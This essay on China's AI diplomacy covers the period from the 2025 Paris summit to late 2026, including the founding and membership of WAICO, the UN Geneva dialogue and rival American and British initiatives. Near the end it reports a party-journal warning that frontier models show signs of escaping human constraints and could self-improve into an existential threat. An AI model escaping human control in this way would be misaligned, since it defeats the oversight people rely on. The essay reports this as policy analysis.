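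Chinese companies pledged more than their government did. Their pledges are voluntary, but they commit model developers to specific work, which the Paris statement does not. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the time of the summit, joining Zhipu AI, which had signed in 2024. Signatories promise to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger protective action. A Chinese industry alliance had its own version, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

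### Authorship and commitment

Zhang's speech and his meeting with Macron, the most visible ways China could have influenced the statement, came too late to shape the wording that EU governments had approved. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that those governments finished approving the statement on the evening of 6 February. The Council's staff sent round the text for adoption the next day, and Zhang did not travel until 9 February.

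Chinese diplomats could have had a say earlier. Meyer describes a working group on AI governance, led by France and India, that met over seven months and involved 29 states. If China took part, it had plenty of chances to propose wording. Only the reference to the World AI Conference points clearly to China, and it is minor. The passages on capacity building and the UN match Beijing's aims, but also those of many other signatories.

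Beijing's best answer to doubts about its commitment is that it meant the signature as one step among several. China had already proposed the Initiative, steered a resolution through the UN and regulated AI at home. It then sent a vice-premier to endorse a statement that gave the Initiative no credit. A state that cared only about prestige might have insisted on a mention. Supporting a text written by others is a mild example of the flexibility that Eckersley counts in a leader's favour.

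There were also signs after Paris that concern about AI safety had reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues read this as a hint that regulation might follow.

This reply makes China look like a reasonable participant, which is roughly what Guo claimed when he spoke of a positive attitude. It gives less support to the stronger claims in the state press. The resolution and the domestic rules came before Paris and did not depend on it, and the April session produced only intentions. No one has been able to identify anything China gave up by signing the statement.

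## What China built after Paris, July 2025 to December 2026

Five months after Paris, China went from signing other governments' texts to proposing its own institution. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, and proposed an intergovernmental body that became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

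*Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lists Li's three themes as wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance. Zhang had asked for much the same in Paris. The Action Plan went further by listing areas for joint work, including AI safety, computing power, data standards and sustainable development, according to Basu's (2026) Carnegie Endowment essay, *China's Pivot on Global AI*. The plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance.

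Basu criticized the WAICO proposal for giving little logistical and administrative detail, and he thought Beijing approached AI governance as a way to entrench state control, with individual liberties a lesser concern. The first criticism was fair at the time. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that the charter had not yet been made public. The foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu had said only that any willing government could join and that the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

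Almost a year passed before the first signing. Xi promoted the proposed organisation at the 2025 summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In June 2026 CGTN (2026) was still reporting that China was "accelerating" the organisation's establishment, and described the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

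### Washington's offer at New Delhi

In Paris, Chinese media had contrasted China, which signed the statement, with the United States, which refused. By the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the two countries also differed in what they were offering. The American delegation came to promote the American AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models and software. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," said Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Basu quotes.

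China was offering technology too, along with a seat in a new organisation. Basu thought Washington was making China's task easier. The Trump administration had cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build digital skills. Its AI Action Plan, he wrote, treated diplomacy only as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

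### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to help set up, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, still took part at working level, and a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke in favour of adoption, growth and liberty.

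UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system, controls on autonomous weapons, and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He also warned against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future (vibe-coding means building software by telling an AI what it should do).

The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity building had been China's main theme at the UN since 2024, so Beijing was offering something that governments wanted. China did not necessarily create that demand, since poorer countries had their own reasons to want training and equipment.

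China's ability to meet that demand depends partly on its computing power. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report in Geneva, estimated that China had about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with roughly 75% for the United States.

The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, since its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues held later in July, some participants thought the Geneva debate had been abstract, while others saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

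### What the founding agreement sets up

Nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that is headquartered in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

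WAICO is outside the UN, although China had spent years arguing that AI governance belonged there. Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some standing.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, summarises the agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Any state may join. SESEC describes no seat for companies, researchers or campaigners, although the Geneva dialogue had given all three a place. This supports Basu's view that Beijing prefers governance by governments.

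The organisation has three work priorities:

- **Capacity building**, through training, joint research, technological cooperation and exchanges on policy.
- **Matching supply with demand**, so that countries wanting AI for particular uses can find partners and build open-source systems together.
- **Support for the UN**, including work on the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

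They do not include drafting technical and ethical guidelines, which Ma had named as the first task a year earlier. China may have found that practical help attracted more governments than rule-making did, or it may have left the rules for the Council to take up later.

Neither the ministry nor SESEC explains how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation or how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. The voting rule matters most for judging China's power, because the other members could outvote China if each member has one vote, but China, as host, could dominate if votes are weighted by contributions.

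The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later Guo Jiakun, the spokesman who had said the Paris signature showed a "positive attitude", told reporters that China was the first country to ratify. According to Xinhua, he said this showed China's sincere wish and "firm commitment" (坚定承诺) to set up the organisation.

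Guo had better grounds for the word this time, because China had put a treaty through its legislature and agreed to host the organisation's headquarters. But the organisation was still in preparation. Guo said China would keep working to turn it into a functioning body, and SESEC had noted in its account of the agreement that the leadership and governance were not yet settled.

### Who joined

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports five of these signatures, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania. By early November Chinese officials counted 38 founding members but did not name the newest one. The table follows SESEC's list of 37, which puts Russia under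 Asia. Countries in bold had also signed the Paris statement.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | **Cambodia**, **China**, **Indonesia**, **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | **Kenya**, **Senegal**, **South Africa**, Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
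| Latin America and the Caribbean | **Brazil**, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | **Serbia**, Belarus | Georgia |

Nine of the 58 Paris signatories, including China, joined WAICO. The 38th member could raise that number to ten. All 27 EU countries, including France, stayed out, as did Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. Their absence is unsurprising because China designed WAICO mainly for developing countries.

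The developing countries that stayed out of WAICO matter more. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, did not join, and neither did Mexico, Nigeria, Chile, Morocco, Rwanda or Thailand. Of the five developing countries that helped found the public-interest AI platform in Paris, only Kenya is on WAICO's list.

About three-quarters of WAICO's known members, including Pakistan and Iran, never signed the Paris statement. Meyer had noticed that both countries were absent from Paris. China found most of its partners through its own diplomacy, and nothing in the membership list suggests that its signature in Paris persuaded them to join.

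The membership of Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran is weak evidence of a wider following for China, because they had political reasons to support a Chinese project and few Western alternatives. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa had more choice. Brazil and Kenya had taken part in the G7 summit in France a month before the signing.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China makes up much of that population, and Russia, China and Brazil much of the territory, so the estimate is a poor measure of how many governments China persuaded.

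Support has also shrunk as China has asked more of other countries. More than 140 states sponsored its 2024 UN resolution, which required nothing further of them. About eighty countries and UN entities belong to a Group of Friends on AI capacity building. It holds seminars and other events, and China and Zambia co-chair it. Thirty-eight countries signed the WAICO agreement, and by early November China had only just become the first to ratify it. WAICO was less than four months old then, so more countries may still join.

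### Technology or Chinese rules

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push on AI or backed the new institutions it proposed. The claim about institutions was out of date by July, when a group of mostly developing countries signed the founding treaty of one such institution.

Basu also predicted that developing countries would not fully align with Beijing's vision of state control, and the signatures do not refute that. He expected them to deal with China, the EU and the United States at the same time, taking whatever served their development. Kazakhstan did almost exactly this. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Three weeks later it sent a deputy prime minister to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

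The official descriptions of WAICO put training, technology and industrial partnerships first. Nothing in the published summaries requires a member to adopt Chinese law or a Chinese position at the UN, so a government that wants engineers trained can join without agreeing with Beijing about censorship or surveillance.

China also hopes to influence rules. At a press briefing on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, discussed WAICO and then said China would work with others to align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Yicai, 2026). Her word for "align", *duijie* (对接), can also mean connecting two systems. She also encouraged countries to build AI systems suited to their own cultures and needs.

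Chinese norms could also spread without a vote. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand a network of cooperation centres that build AI infrastructure and train people, such as one it runs with Laos. He warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever customers use it. Chinese technical standards may also come with Chinese equipment. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

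Basu also expects China to use WAICO to agree positions among its members and then take them to the UN. Members that went along with this would be following China more closely than they do by signing a document, and this would be easy to check. If they begin to propose common texts or vote as a group on AI at the General Assembly, China will have gained political support as well as customers.

### American and British counter-moves

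The United States launched its own initiative, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Chile, joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues.

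The American statement and the Chinese organisation have almost the same number of governments, 35 and 38, but the commitments differ because the American statement creates no organisation. Washington did offer money for Pax Silica. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. China's announcements about WAICO give no comparable sum.

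Pax Silica's founders want secure supplies for the United States and its partners, while China aims its offer at countries that fear being left out of such arrangements. Neither power has a settled bloc. Chile and Kazakhstan, both Paris signatories, joined the American initiative, but only Kazakhstan also joined WAICO.

Britain made a different bid on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

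The compact would compete with WAICO for diplomatic attention, but China would take part in the discussions because it belongs to the G20, as do Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. Britain had complained in Paris that the statement lacked practical clarity on governance. Disclosure and independent checks would address that complaint if governments accepted them, but the compact was still a proposal in early December.

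### Beijing and loss of control

The British proposal relates to a danger that official Chinese writers had begun to discuss more openly. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

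The essay is good evidence that the party leadership allows, and perhaps encourages, serious discussion of extreme risks. The Paris statement had not mentioned loss of control, and neither Guo nor Zhang had raised it in the remarks that Chinese sources published. But an essay in a party journal does not bind the government, and WAICO's three priorities include no work specifically on frontier models.

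In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese research institute, came closer to a practical proposal. At a UN-backed AI summit in Geneva, it invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing advanced models. Ministers in Seoul had planned shared testing in 2024, but China declined to join them. The institute's initiative is voluntary, so it does not reverse that decision. The Manchester Compact may give Beijing a chance to reverse it, since independent checks on AI would require far more of China than its signature in Paris did.
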